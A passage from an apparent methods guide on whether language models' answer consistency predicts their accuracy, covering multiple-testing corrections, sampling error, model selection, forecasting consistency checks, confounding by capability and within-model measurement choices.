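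Trying both Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients also makes a false alarm more likely, as does computing agreement over five and then ten repetitions, or leaving out a model after seeing that it weakens the correlation. Real measures tend to overlap, so ten of them are less likely to produce a false alarm than ten independent ones, but more likely than a single measure.

The simplest correction divides .05 by the number of measures, so with ten measures the *p*-value has to be below .005. With six models, the rank test can give a *p*-value that low only if the two rankings match perfectly or are exactly reversed, because the next-lowest possible value is .017. In the study of models' self-descriptions, Contreras also correlated those descriptions with standard personality scores and used a slightly less strict version of this correction for the 25 correlations. The largest, .53, would have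 been significant as a single test, but none was significant after the correction.

The evaluator can account for the overlap between measures by shuffling the data. This means assigning the six accuracies to the models in a different order, recomputing all ten correlations and recording the largest in absolute value. Repeating this for all 720 orders shows how large the strongest of the ten correlations tends to be by chance. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) used the same principle for 18 ways of grouping tests of how persuasive language models are.

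Better still, an evaluator can choose one measure, the models, the coefficient and the result that would count as success before seeing any accuracies. Siddiqui and Perera (2026), in *RehearsalBench*, registered such criteria before testing whether models that forecast well in simulated call centres also forecast well for 33 real organizational changes. An evaluator who has already tried ten measures can test the best one on new models.

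### Errors in the points themselves

Each model's accuracy is also an estimate, because another set of questions would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *N* independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/N). For model C, whose accuracy is .60, the standard error is .049 with 100 questions and .015 with 1,000.

In the six-model table, such errors are small compared with the differences between models. They matter much more when the models are close together. Suppose the true accuracies of six models run from .70 to .80 in equal steps. The variance between models is .0014, but with 100 questions the sampling variance is about .0019, so more than half of the observed variation would be noise. Random errors weaken a correlation according to

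observed r ≈ true r × √(reliability of the measure × reliability of accuracy)

where reliability is the share of the observed variance that reflects real differences. Here the reliability of accuracy is about .43, and a true correlation of .86 would come out at about .56 even if the agreement figures were exact. With 1,000 questions it would be .80. The loss is smaller when all models answer the same questions, because an unusually easy set raises all their accuracies together.

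If the evaluator computes agreement and accuracy from the same answers, the errors in the two estimates can also be correlated. When a model tends to be right where it is consistent, a lucky draw of questions raises both averages. The covariance between models then increases by the within-model covariance divided by the number of questions. This increase would be negligible in the six-model table, but it could matter for very similar models and short tests. Measuring agreement on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other removes the problem if the questions in one half are unrelated to those in the other.

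A plot of the models should include error bars, but the usual formula is unreliable for small tests. If a model answers 18 of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a 95% interval from .77 to 1.03, although accuracy can't exceed 1. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), such intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which in this example runs from .70 to .97.

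### Resampling and leaving models out

Bootstrapping, introduced above for questions, can also estimate how much the correlation depends on the choice of models. The evaluator has to resample whole models, keeping each model's answers together. If several models belong to one family, it is better to resample whole families. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) resamples at two levels, first drawing from 53 "runners", each with its own set of answered cases, and then drawing cases within each runner.

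The bootstrap can't make up for a shortage of models. When an evaluator draws six models from six with replacement, a typical sample contains only four different models, and about a third of the samples don't include F. Every sample comes from the same six models, so the bootstrap can't show what a different kind of model would do.

Leaving out one model at a time is easier to interpret. In the six-model table, *r* ranges from .76 without F to .90 without D, and the rank test's *p*-value rises above .05 whichever model is missing. If the models belong to the three families described above, *r* falls to .50 without E and F and rises to .92 without C and D. These ranges show how much the correlation depends on particular models or families, but they aren't confidence intervals. A correlation can look stable in this check and still be very uncertain. Here, *r* stays at .76 or higher whichever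 model is removed, but Fisher's interval extends down to .15.

Contreras's study uses most of these precautions. Its criterion is human ratings of behaviour, so its results don't show whether consistency or confidence predicts accuracy, but its methods would suit that question too. The 25 models come from 17 developers, and Contreras says they are not independent draws and the effective sample is smaller than 25. The bootstrap intervals for single traits extend about .35 to .45 on either side of the estimate. When Contreras left out one developer at a time, the correlation for wordiness, .40 in the full sample, ranged from .20 to .47. No correlation with an absolute value of at least .20 changed sign.

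The human ratings were also noisy. Their reliability ranged from .31 to .62 across traits, so even perfect self-descriptions could have correlated with them at only about .55 to .78. For four of the five traits, the correlations stayed small after a correction for this noise, so it probably does not explain the weak results.

Contreras registered the study before collecting data and lists every later change, including the replacement of three models and the correction of a scoring mistake. An earlier version had failed to reverse some questionnaire items, and correcting this removed a positive correlation for guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse requests. A plot shows all 25 models on each trait, so readers can see individual mismatches. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded.

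### How many models are enough

Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, preferably more, chosen at random from the whole range of sizes, designs and training methods. With few models, the correlation between two benchmarks had a standard deviation of nearly .25 across different selections of models. For one pair of benchmarks, it ranged from about .65 to .99. These figures are for Kendall's coefficient, another measure of how well two rankings agree. They compare benchmarks, but a correlation between consistency and accuracy depends just as much on which models are chosen.

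Ten models is a minimum and doesn't guarantee a precise result. With ten, an observed correlation of .50 has a Fisher interval of −.19 to .86. Dementaviciute and colleagues used 15 models, which they considered enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none. With 15, the standard error of a rank correlation is about .27 when the true value is near zero. Contreras estimates that it takes about 50 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .40. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which correlates benchmarks with one another, requires each pair of benchmarks to have more than 100 models in common to keep the standard error below about .1.

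Published correlations often rest on far fewer models. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, includes a pair of benchmarks in its correlation chart if they have at least five models in common. Such a chart is useful for finding relations worth testing, but with only five models, the true correlation could be close to zero even if the measured one is .90. Once each model has answered enough questions to distinguish its score from the closest scores, it is better to spend the remaining budget on models from new developers than on more questions for the same models.

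## What a correlation across models has shown and what it can be used for

The strongest published evidence that more consistent language models are also more accurate comes from forecasting. Paleka and colleagues, whose consistency checks appear above, tested whether models that violate fewer checks make better forecasts. The correlation was .92 for one check but close to zero or negative for several others.

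### Logical checks on forecasts

Each check starts from one or more ordinary forecasting questions, from which a language model writes logically related ones. The forecaster (a model with a particular prompt) receives every question in a separate query, and the size of the violation depends only on the probabilities it gives. For probabilities *p* and *q* of an event and its opposite, the trader's guaranteed profit, introduced earlier, is

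−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

This is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. It is about .057 for .89 and .01, compared with .01 for the earlier pair of .5 and .6, although both totals are off by .10. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where a difference of ten percentage points changes the odds much more. A second measure, which Paleka and colleagues call frequentist, compares the violation with the random error of a hypothetical forecaster who estimates probabilities by simulating the world many times.

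They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of .8 scores .04 if the event happens and .64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always answers .5 gets .25. Lower is better for both Brier scores and violations, so a positive correlation between them means that more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate.

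The questions came from news articles and two prediction sites, Metaculus and Manifold, and all resolved between May and August 2024. The table gives the correlation between violations and Brier scores for each check.

| Check and condition | Site questions, trader's profit | Site questions, frequentist | News questions, trader's profit | News questions, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional: P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | .92 | .87 | .71 | .69 |
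| Double conditional: the same with three events | .78 | .71 | .75 | .69 |
| But: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | .20 | .67 | .63 | .77 |
| And: P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | .68 | .72 | .54 | .71 |
| Paraphrase: reworded questions get equal probabilities | .57 | .61 | .13 | .24 |
| Consequence: P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | .51 | .52 | .21 | .30 |
| Expected evidence: P(A) is the weighted average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B) | .20 | .77 | −.11 | .06 |
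| And/or: P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | .20 | .25 | .02 | .06 |
| Or: P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | .14 | .24 | −.24 | −.31 |
| Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | .60 | .67 | −.36 | −.13 |
| All ten combined | .62 | .85 | .49 | .66 |

Only one of the 40 correlations between a single check and forecasting performance is above .9, although Paleka and colleagues write that some checks correlate that strongly. That value is probably somewhat too high, because it is the largest of 40. The four combined figures, all positive, are a safer summary.

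The paper lists 15 forecasters, but they use only nine model versions from three companies, because six of the models appear both with and without written reasoning. The plots show 14 forecasters for the site questions and 12 for the news questions. With nine models instead of 14 points, Fisher's interval for the correlation of .92 would run from .66 to .98, and even this calculation counts two versions of GPT-4o as unrelated. As a useful precaution, Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than .25, because a very weak and inconsistent forecaster would have made the correlation look stronger.

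The checks may differ so much partly because a forecaster can pass some of them without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering .5 to every question satisfies the negation, paraphrase, expected-evidence, consequence, "and", "or", and "and/or" checks. It fails only the two conditional checks and the "but" check (for the conditional check, .5 × .5 is .25, not .5). On the news questions, those three checks have the highest correlations on the trader's measure. This explanation is incomplete, since the "and" check also has a high correlation, and the "but" check reaches only .20 on the site questions with the same measure.

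### Ratings of philosophical arguments

Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theory researcher, looked for the same relation in philosophy, where experts often disagree about the right answer but can still agree that two versions of a question should get the same answer. His preliminary study uses a dataset called LMCA, which according to Epoch AI consists of 560 texts that take a position, 1,461 critiques of them and 2,140 expert ratings of those critiques. Under the prompt in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), a model rates a critique from 0 to 1, mainly by how serious a problem it is for the argument it criticizes.

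Oesterheld had models reword critiques slightly and approved 398 of the rewordings by hand. Each model then rated each wording 20 to 40 times. For every pair he estimated the squared difference between the model's average ratings of the two wordings. Simply squaring the observed difference would give too high a figure, because two averages differ by chance even if the wording has no effect. He therefore subtracted the part due to chance:

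(x̄ − ȳ)² − (s²ₓ + s²ᵧ)/n

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average ratings of the two wordings, s²ₓ and s²ᵧ are the variances of the single ratings, and *n* is the number of ratings per wording. If single ratings have a standard deviation of .2 and *n* is 20, the correction is .004. Without it, a model whose ratings didn't depend on the wording would seem to change its rating by about .06.

The last step divides the result by the variance of the model's ratings over the whole dataset. Otherwise a model that gave almost every critique the same rating would look very consistent. Suppose one model's ratings have a variance of .01 and its average squared difference between wordings is .001. A second model makes the same judgements but gives them in a range one tenth as wide, so both figures are 100 times smaller. The second model seems 100 times as consistent until the division, which gives both models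 an inconsistency of .1. Oesterheld notes that the measure still has a weakness, because a model can increase its variance by giving many ratings of exactly 0 or 1, which may even make it easier to rate two wordings alike.

He measured accuracy by the model's loss, a weighted share of the pairs of critiques that it ranks in the opposite order from the experts. Across 32 models, inconsistency and loss had a Pearson correlation of .38 (*p* = .030). Including one outlier, a Qwen model about ten times as inconsistent as the next, reduced this to .19 (*p* = .30) but barely changed Spearman's coefficient, which went from .36 to .35. Oesterheld concludes that better models tend to be more consistent but that the relation can't be very strong. GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest model in its series, was one of the most consistent.

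### Consistent and wrong

In both studies the more consistent models tended to be better, but a high consistency score by itself doesn't show that a model is good. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) showed four models the eye charts that opticians use for people who can't read. Each chart contains 61 copies of the letter E, and the task is to say which way each one points. On four of the charts, all the letters point the same way, so the model is in effect answering the same question 61 times. Wasif and colleagues counted a model as consistent on a chart if it gave all the letters the same label.

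Gemini in its faster mode was consistent in 96% of these trials, but only 43.0% of its answers across all charts were correct. It read most letters as pointing right, which gave it high accuracy on the chart where they all did. On the three charts where they all pointed left, up or down, its accuracy was 11.0%, 0.0% and 1.4%.

The other three models had a consistency of 98% to 100% in the same mode, with accuracies of 64.1% to 97.0%. The correlation across the four models, calculated from these published figures, is about .93. Four models are far too few to establish a relation, but the example shows that the correlation can be very high even when one model is almost perfectly consistent and wrong more than half the time. The correlation depends on how the models differ from one another, and here a four-point difference in consistency goes with a 54-point difference in accuracy.

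To explain the negative correlation among their smaller models, Lunardi and colleagues similarly suggest that weak models may repeat the same wrong answer however the question is worded. Their accuracy table fits this explanation. On each of six benchmarks, six of the 34 models have nearly the same accuracy as one another, and their accuracies average .24. A model would score about that on four-option questions by always choosing the same option number.

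### General capability as a common cause

A more capable model may be more consistent and more accurate without either causing the other. A comment on Oesterheld's post objects that consistency under rewording clearly rises with capability, which probably confounds many of the results. Paleka and colleagues also attribute part of their correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

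Consistency can rise with capability even when a question has more than one correct answer. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's models to continue number sequences that had two or more correct continuations. Average consistency ranged from 67% to 82% and increased with capability. Knowing a single right answer therefore can't explain why the more capable models were more consistent.

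A partial correlation estimates how much of a relation remains after taking a third quantity into account. If *x* is consistency, *y* accuracy and *g* general capability, it is

(rₓᵧ − rₓg rᵧg) / √[(1 − rₓg²)(1 − rᵧg²)]

In the six-model table, the correlation between agreement and accuracy (rₓᵧ) is .86. If capability correlated at .90 with each, it would by itself produce a correlation of .90 × .90, or .81, between them. The partial correlation, controlling for capability, would be only .24.

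*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of −.80 across eight models between an entropy score and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. In a further analysis, the correlation weakened to −.29 (*p* = .48). The paper concludes that, with eight models, the relation can't be separated from a general effect of scale.

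The forecasting results are harder to explain in this way. Paleka and colleagues also correlated the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, and got .55 for the site questions and .38 for the news questions. If MMLU scores fully captured the common cause and nothing else linked consistency to accuracy, the correlations for consistency couldn't exceed these figures, because each would equal the MMLU correlation multiplied by the correlation between MMLU scores and consistency, which is at most 1. All four combined correlations are higher. But MMLU is only a rough measure of capability, and they had to match some forecasters to the nearest available MMLU score. The common cause could also be more specific, such as skill in reasoning about probabilities. With only 12 or 14 points, the differences between the correlations may also be due to chance.

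A correlation between consistency and accuracy across models can be useful even when both have a common cause. A buyer who knows nothing else about two models can prefer the more consistent one, but may learn very little more from consistency if they already have the models' general benchmark scores.

### Making one model more consistent

A common cause of consistency and accuracy matters most to a developer who wants to improve a model. Models that answer more consistently may be more accurate, but turning off the randomness in a model's output also makes its answers more consistent, without adding to its knowledge.

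Paleka and colleagues tested this with forecasts. They asked GPT-4o-mini logically related questions and replaced its answers with the nearest probabilities that satisfied a check. "Nearest" here means the probabilities a trader would bet on to guarantee the largest profit. They repeated the procedure up to four times. The table shows the results for the news questions after four rounds.

| Check enforced | Average violation of that check, before and after | Average violation, all ten checks | Brier score |
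|---|---|---|---|
| None | | .030 | .185 |
| Negation | .036 → .004 | .046 | .201 |
| Paraphrase | .013 → .002 | .026 | .175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | .036 → .003 and .013 → .001 | .031 | .202 |
| Expected evidence | .015 → .007 | .017 | .173 |

The procedure always reduced violations of the check it enforced. But enforcing negation made the forecasts less accurate and raised violations of the conditional check from .062 to .131. Enforcing paraphrase or expected evidence improved the Brier score slightly. Even these improvements may not come from consistency, because the paraphrase procedure averages the forecasts for several wordings (on the log-odds scale), which removes some random error. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy. They warn that a model trained on such checks could learn to pass them without forecasting better.

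Oesterheld tried a cruder intervention. He ran GPT-5 Nano in 116 settings, each combining a random temperature (which controls how random the output is) with a prompt assembled at random from expert-written instructions and examples. Inconsistency and loss correlated at .24 across the settings (*p* = .0095). He doubts that temperature explains this, because it had no significant relation to either quantity. For Claude Haiku 3, the correlation across 105 settings was .03 (*p* = .78), but the data were incomplete because Anthropic had retired the model.

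All the settings in each experiment use the same model, so differences between models can't produce the correlation. Still, a prompt that explains the task well could be a common cause of both higher consistency and higher accuracy. The experiments therefore test whether choosing prompts by their consistency tends to select better ones. For GPT-5 Nano, this tendency is weak. If consistency and loss are normally distributed, the most consistent of 116 settings is about 2.5 standard deviations more consistent than average, but its expected loss is only .24 × 2.5, or .6, standard deviations better than average. Oesterheld's estimates for single settings were very noisy, so more samples might reveal a stronger relation.

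Later work treats consistency as part of the skill itself. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes nearly 14,000 model-generated consistency constraints on conceptual questions. The researchers approved 567 of them by hand and included those in an overall index of conceptual reasoning. Because such an index already includes consistency, citing a correlation between the two as evidence that consistency predicts competence would be misleading.

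### Ranking models

Ranking requires the least from a correlation, because the evaluator needs only the order of the models and not their accuracies. In the six-model table, agreement orders 13 of the 15 pairs correctly. For two models chosen at random from a large population in which both quantities are normally distributed, the chance that the more consistent one is also the more accurate is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

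This is 83% for a correlation of .86, 67% for .50 and 62% for .38, the value in Oesterheld's study. With no correlation it would be 50%.

Buyers usually choose between models with similar agreement, where consistency is a less reliable guide to which model is more accurate. If we knew the line through the six points and the scatter around it exactly, the more consistent of two new models would be the more accurate one 91% of the time when their agreements differed by .20, but only 63% of the time when they differed by .05.

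Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, found such a difference among real models. They had 24 models judge which of two models' responses to a user's question was better. They scored a judge's consistency on each pair of models as 1 − 4p(1 − p), where *p* is the share of the pair's contests in which the judge prefers a given one of the two. The score is 1 if the judge always prefers the same model and 0 if it prefers each half the time. They then compared this consistency score with the judge's own Elo score, a rating based on how often people prefer its responses to those of other models. Elo scores measure human preference, not accuracy, but the problem of ranking models is the same.

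Across all 24 judges the correlation was .91, and a judge's consistency rank differed from its Elo rank by 2.8 places on average. Within the weakest, middle and strongest groups, the correlations were .74, .76 and .12. Llama 3.1 405B was the most consistent judge but only sixth by Elo. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't yet distinguish between the best models. It also works best on contests between models of very different strength, so the evaluator needs some idea in advance of which models are strong.

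*ConsistencyChecker* (2025) makes a less precise comparison, between its ranking of six models and the rankings from the 2024 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. It reports that in most cases at least four of the six models share the same order. If this means that some four models have the same relative order in both rankings, two random rankings would agree this well 29% of the time.

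How models rank on consistency also depends on the kind of consistency measured. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) had three models rank items in four datasets and measured consistency both within one run and between repeated runs. Qwen was the most consistent of the three between runs and the least consistent within a run. An evaluator who ranks models by consistency therefore needs to know which measure correlates with accuracy on similar tasks, and can't assume that another measure will correlate as well.

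### Screening out weak models

Low consistency is good evidence for an evaluator who only wants to exclude poor models before testing the rest properly. If each question has one right answer, a model can't be right more often than it gives its most frequent answer. In the earlier example, a model names Canberra four times out of five, so at most four of its five replies can be correct. If the most frequent answer makes up 70% of a model's replies on average, its single replies are at most 70% accurate. This limit follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on any correlation.

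High consistency does not guarantee any minimum accuracy. A screen that required at least 95% consistency would have accepted all four models in the eye-chart study in their faster modes, including Gemini. Including questions whose right answers are known to differ, as with charts on which the letters point in different directions, can help identify a model that is consistent only because it gives the same answer to all of them.

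In the data of Ramaswamy and colleagues, all ten judges with a consistency score above .20 have Elo scores of at least 1206, and all 14 below it have at most 1190. The .20 threshold looks perfect partly because it was chosen after seeing the data. In the six-model table, requiring an agreement of at least .65 would keep C, E and F and exclude D, which is more accurate than C. Excluding D matters little if there are plenty of other models, but more if D is the only one the buyer can afford.

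### Predicting the accuracy of an unlabelled model

To predict a new model's accuracy, an evaluator needs the line through the points as well as the correlation. For the six-model table, the line is

accuracy = .65 + 1.046 × (agreement − .658)

A seventh model, with an agreement of .75, has a predicted accuracy of .746, or about .75. A 95% prediction interval shows where the accuracy of such a model is likely to lie:

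predicted accuracy ± t × s × √[1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

The typical distance of the points from the line, *s*, is .108. Fitting the line to six models leaves four degrees of freedom, so *t* is 2.776. The square root is 1.11, which accounts for the new model's own scatter and the uncertainty in the line. The interval is .746 ± .334, which runs from .41 to the maximum of 1. The seventh model could be about as poor as A or better than F.

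Labelling some of the model's answers would be far more informative than predicting its accuracy from agreement. If someone checks 100 randomly chosen answers and 75 are correct, the usual 95% interval is about plus or minus 8.5 percentage points. By the same rough formula, even seven answers would give plus or minus 32 points, slightly better than the prediction from agreement. With an unlimited number of models and the same scatter, the prediction's interval would still be plus or minus 21 points, about what 16 labelled answers provide. Combining the prediction from agreement with 100 labelled answers would narrow their interval only to about plus or minus 8.0 points.

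Ramaswamy and colleagues predicted Elo scores from consistency with an average error of 35.2 points. Guessing the average score for every model would have given an average error of 78 points, so using consistency cut the error by more than half. But they measured this error on the same 24 models they used to fit the line, and the error for new models would probably be somewhat larger. Prediction from consistency is most useful when labels are not yet available, as with forecasts of distant events. It is a poor substitute for labels when an expert can check 100 answers in an afternoon.

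### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

Older work estimates accuracy directly from disagreement, without fitting a line to labelled models. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks of the same design to classify images and other data, then compared their answers on new, unlabelled examples. The share of examples on which the two disagreed nearly equalled the share that each got wrong.

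*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a thesis, proves that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the networks satisfy a form of calibration. Suppose that for a group of pictures, 80% of the networks answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog", and that 80% of the pictures show cats and the rest show dogs. The probability that a randomly chosen network is wrong is .8 × .2 + .2 × .8 = .32. The probability that two randomly chosen networks disagree is also 1 − (.8² + .2²) = .32. If all the pictures showed dogs, the networks would not be calibrated, and the error rate would be .80 while the disagreement rate would still be .32.

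Jiang and colleagues observed this calibration in their experiments but didn't prove that it must hold. Kirsch and Gal (2022) showed in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when an estimate of the error is most needed. Checking the calibration on a new dataset also requires labels, which the method is meant to do without.

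Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, used a larger collection of networks to predict accuracy on a new kind of data. For each pair of networks, they plotted how often the two agreed on familiar data against how often they agreed on the new data. When these points lay on a line, the networks' accuracies on the two kinds of data usually lay on a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. An evaluator can therefore find the line from agreement alone and use it to estimate accuracy on the new data from known accuracy on the familiar data. The method shouldn't be used if the agreement points don't form a line. Baek and colleagues found the pattern across many networks and datasets but don't claim that it is universal. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) applies the method to foundation models, the large general-purpose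 models that include today's language models.

The eye-chart study applied a simpler version to current commercial models. For each letter, Wasif and colleagues took the most frequent answer across all models, modes and operators, and measured how often each model agreed with it. Across the eight combinations of model and mode, this agreement had a correlation of .998 with accuracy, and the two percentages were close. Gemini in its faster mode had answered consistently despite its many errors, but it agreed with the consensus only 44.2% of the time and was right 43.0% of the time.

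The method depends on the consensus being right, which it usually was in this study. If most models made the same mistake, they would look accurate and a model that answered correctly would look wrong. Wasif and colleagues note that each model's agreement with the consensus was slightly inflated because its own answers counted toward it. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that language models share many errors, so a consensus needs checking against at least some known answers before anyone relies on it.

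### Carrying the relation to a field without keys

An evaluator without an answer key has to measure the correlation in a field where answers are available and assume that it holds in the field being evaluated. Data from the first field can't test that assumption. Paleka and colleagues suggest that their consistency checks can compare forecasters on events up to 2028, although the questions they used to measure the correlations resolved within a few months of each other in 2024. They call it a hypothesis that the correlations extend to longer periods and better forecasters, and say that their small selection of forecasters may not represent future ones.

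In their own results, the correlation sometimes changed a lot even between similar fields. With the trader's measure, the negation check had a correlation of .60 with Brier scores on the site questions and −.36 on the news questions. Someone who relied on the first figure and used the negation check to choose a forecaster for the news questions would have tended to choose a worse one. The conditional check's correlations were more stable, at .92 and .71. A correlation that holds across several fields is a better reason to trust a measure in a new field than a high correlation in only one.

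A ranking of models by agreement can stay accurate even when predictions of their accuracy become wrong. Suppose the six models are tested in a harder field, where each has the same agreement as before but its accuracy is .15 lower. The correlation is still .86 and agreement still orders 13 of the 15 pairs correctly, but the line fitted to the earlier results overestimates accuracy by .15 on average. If instead the weaker models repeat a common misconception, their agreement rises while their accuracy falls, and the ranking becomes wrong too.

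The best available test is to predict the models' accuracies in a field that has an answer key, without using the key. The evaluator fits the line relating consistency to accuracy in one field, uses it to predict accuracies in a second, and then checks the predictions against the second field's key. It is best to repeat this with several fields, including some that resemble the target field in difficulty and type of question. In the target field itself, experts can often label a small random sample of answers from a few models that differ widely in consistency. With 100 labeled answers from each, two models whose accuracies differ by 30 points would almost certainly come out in the right order. If the more consistent model were less accurate, the evaluator would know not to rank the other models by consistency in the target field.

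## Measuring the correlation within one model

Measuring the correlation within one model, such as C in the six-model table, requires that model's results on individual questions. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as correct, how many samples to draw per question, which coefficient to use and how to estimate the uncertainty, and each choice can change the result.

### What counts as correct

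Suppose C answers a question ten times and is right six times. The evaluator could score one response, which has a 60% chance of being right, use the share of correct samples, .6, or score the majority answer (the most frequent one), which is right and counts as 1. Now suppose that on another question C gives the same wrong answer six times and the right one four times. Its agreement, meaning here the share of samples that give the majority answer, is .6 on both questions. From the first question to the second, the share of correct samples drops only from .6 to .4, but the majority answer's score drops from 1 to 0.

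The label should match what users receive. A system that asks a model ten times and takes a vote delivers the majority answer, while a chatbot that replies once delivers a single response. Scoring single responses gives a lower correlation than using the share of correct samples, because it adds the luck of the draw:

r with one response = r with the share of correct samples × (SD of the share / SD of one response's score)

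SD is the standard deviation across questions. Suppose C's agreement correlates at .40 with the share of correct samples, the share has an SD of .35, and the correctness of a single response has an SD of .49. The correlation between agreement and the correctness of one response is then .40 × .35/.49, or .29. The formula holds only if the evaluator leaves the scored response out when computing agreement.

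The share of correct samples can also be misleading when the application uses majority answers. When the majority answer is correct, the share of correct samples equals the agreement. A model whose majority answers are all correct would therefore have a correlation of exactly 1, even though it has no wrong majority answers for agreement to distinguish from correct ones. When the majority answer is wrong, higher agreement means that fewer samples can be correct, which lowers the correlation.

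Kaihua Ding's audit of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, reports both versions. On a set of science questions, the correlation for GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model, was .12 with the share of correct samples and .21 with whether the majority answer was correct. For GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step, the correlations were .54 and .38. Neither label gives consistently higher correlations, so studies that use different labels aren't directly comparable.

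### How many samples

With few samples, measured agreement tends to be too high. If C is equally likely to give either of two answers, its true agreement is .50. But at least two of any three samples must match, so agreement measured with three samples averages .75. The average falls to .62 with ten samples and .56 with 50.

Sampling each question only a few times also adds random error, which weakens the measured correlation. Suppose C's true agreement is around .70 and varies between questions with an SD of .20. By the reliability formula in the chapter on small numbers of models, a true correlation of .40 would then be measured as about .28 with five samples per question, .32 with ten and .38 with 50.

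Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gives a margin of error for agreement on one question, without assuming anything about how the model's answers are distributed. For *k* samples and a confidence of 95%, the margin is √(ln 40/(2k)). This is .30 for 20 samples and .43 for ten, but .78 for three, which is too wide to be useful. The margin is only a rough guide because the proof treats the majority answer as known in advance, although the same samples determine it. Over many questions the errors partly cancel, and even three samples can separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones, as Mehta's results below show.

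Once each question has about 20 samples, adding questions is usually better than adding more samples per question. An observed correlation of .30 has a 95% Fisher interval of .11 to .47 with 100 questions and .21 to .39 with 400, however many samples each question has.

The evaluator should also check that the samples vary. Mehta set the temperature to 0.7, but Gemini 3 Pro still repeated the same actions in more than 99% of runs until Mehta changed a second setting that controls randomness. Without that check, Gemini would have looked almost perfectly consistent.

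### Which coefficient

If the label is right or wrong, Spearman's coefficient has a disadvantage. When no scores are tied, it depends on both the AUROC and the model's accuracy *p*:

ρ = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p))

A perfect measure has an AUROC of 1 for both models, but its Spearman coefficient is .85 for model C, which is right 60% of the time, and only .52 for model F, which is right 90% of the time. AUROC is therefore better for comparing models of different accuracy.

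Ties are common because a model often gives the same answer every time. They lower the AUROC that corresponds to a given Spearman coefficient, so solving the formula for AUROC gives an upper limit. A report should state how many questions have full agreement, since the measure can't rank those answers against each other.

### What to resample

An evaluator who asks 200 questions 50 times each has 10,000 samples but only 200 questions, so here too a bootstrap should redraw whole questions with all their samples.

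When several people run the same model, their prompts add another source of variation. In Ding's study, 53 people ran the models and produced 5,300 results on only 394 questions. The two-level resampling described earlier (people, then their questions) doesn't fully account for questions that several people shared, so Ding also resampled whole questions. For one correlation of .59, two-level resampling gave an interval of .37 to .75, and resampling whole questions gave .53 to .65. In that group, differences between people seem to have mattered more than the choice of questions. For a correlation of .20, the two intervals were nearly the same, .07 to .33 and .09 to .32. When the intervals differ, the wider one is safer.

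### Agreement on science and mathematics questions

Students in a graduate computer science course ran Ding's experiments. Each student compared one of three pairs of conditions: GPT-4.1 nano and the larger GPT-4.1 mini, mini with and without an instruction to reason step by step, or mini and the full GPT-4.1. They drew 50 samples per question in each condition, 265,000 in all. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. The table shows the average agreement, the share of majority answers that were right, and Spearman's coefficient between agreement and whether the majority answer was right.

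| Model | GPQA agreement | GPQA accuracy | GPQA correlation | AIME agreement | AIME accuracy | AIME correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano | .76 | .40 | .21 | .39 | .23 | .47 |
| mini, compared with nano | .83 | .51 | .30 | .51 | .32 | .59 |
| mini, direct answer | .80 | .52 | .26 | .58 | .36 | .55 |
| mini, step by step | .79 | .58 | .38 | .61 | .44 | .58 |
| mini, compared with GPT-4.1 | .82 | .52 | .35 | .46 | .24 | .52 |
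| GPT-4.1 | .89 | .48 | .20 | .46 | .17 | .31 |

All 12 correlations are positive and remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Ding calls them weak, which fits the low end of the range better than the high end. By the formula above, the lowest correlation (.20) corresponds to an AUROC of at most .62, and the highest (.59) to at most .87.

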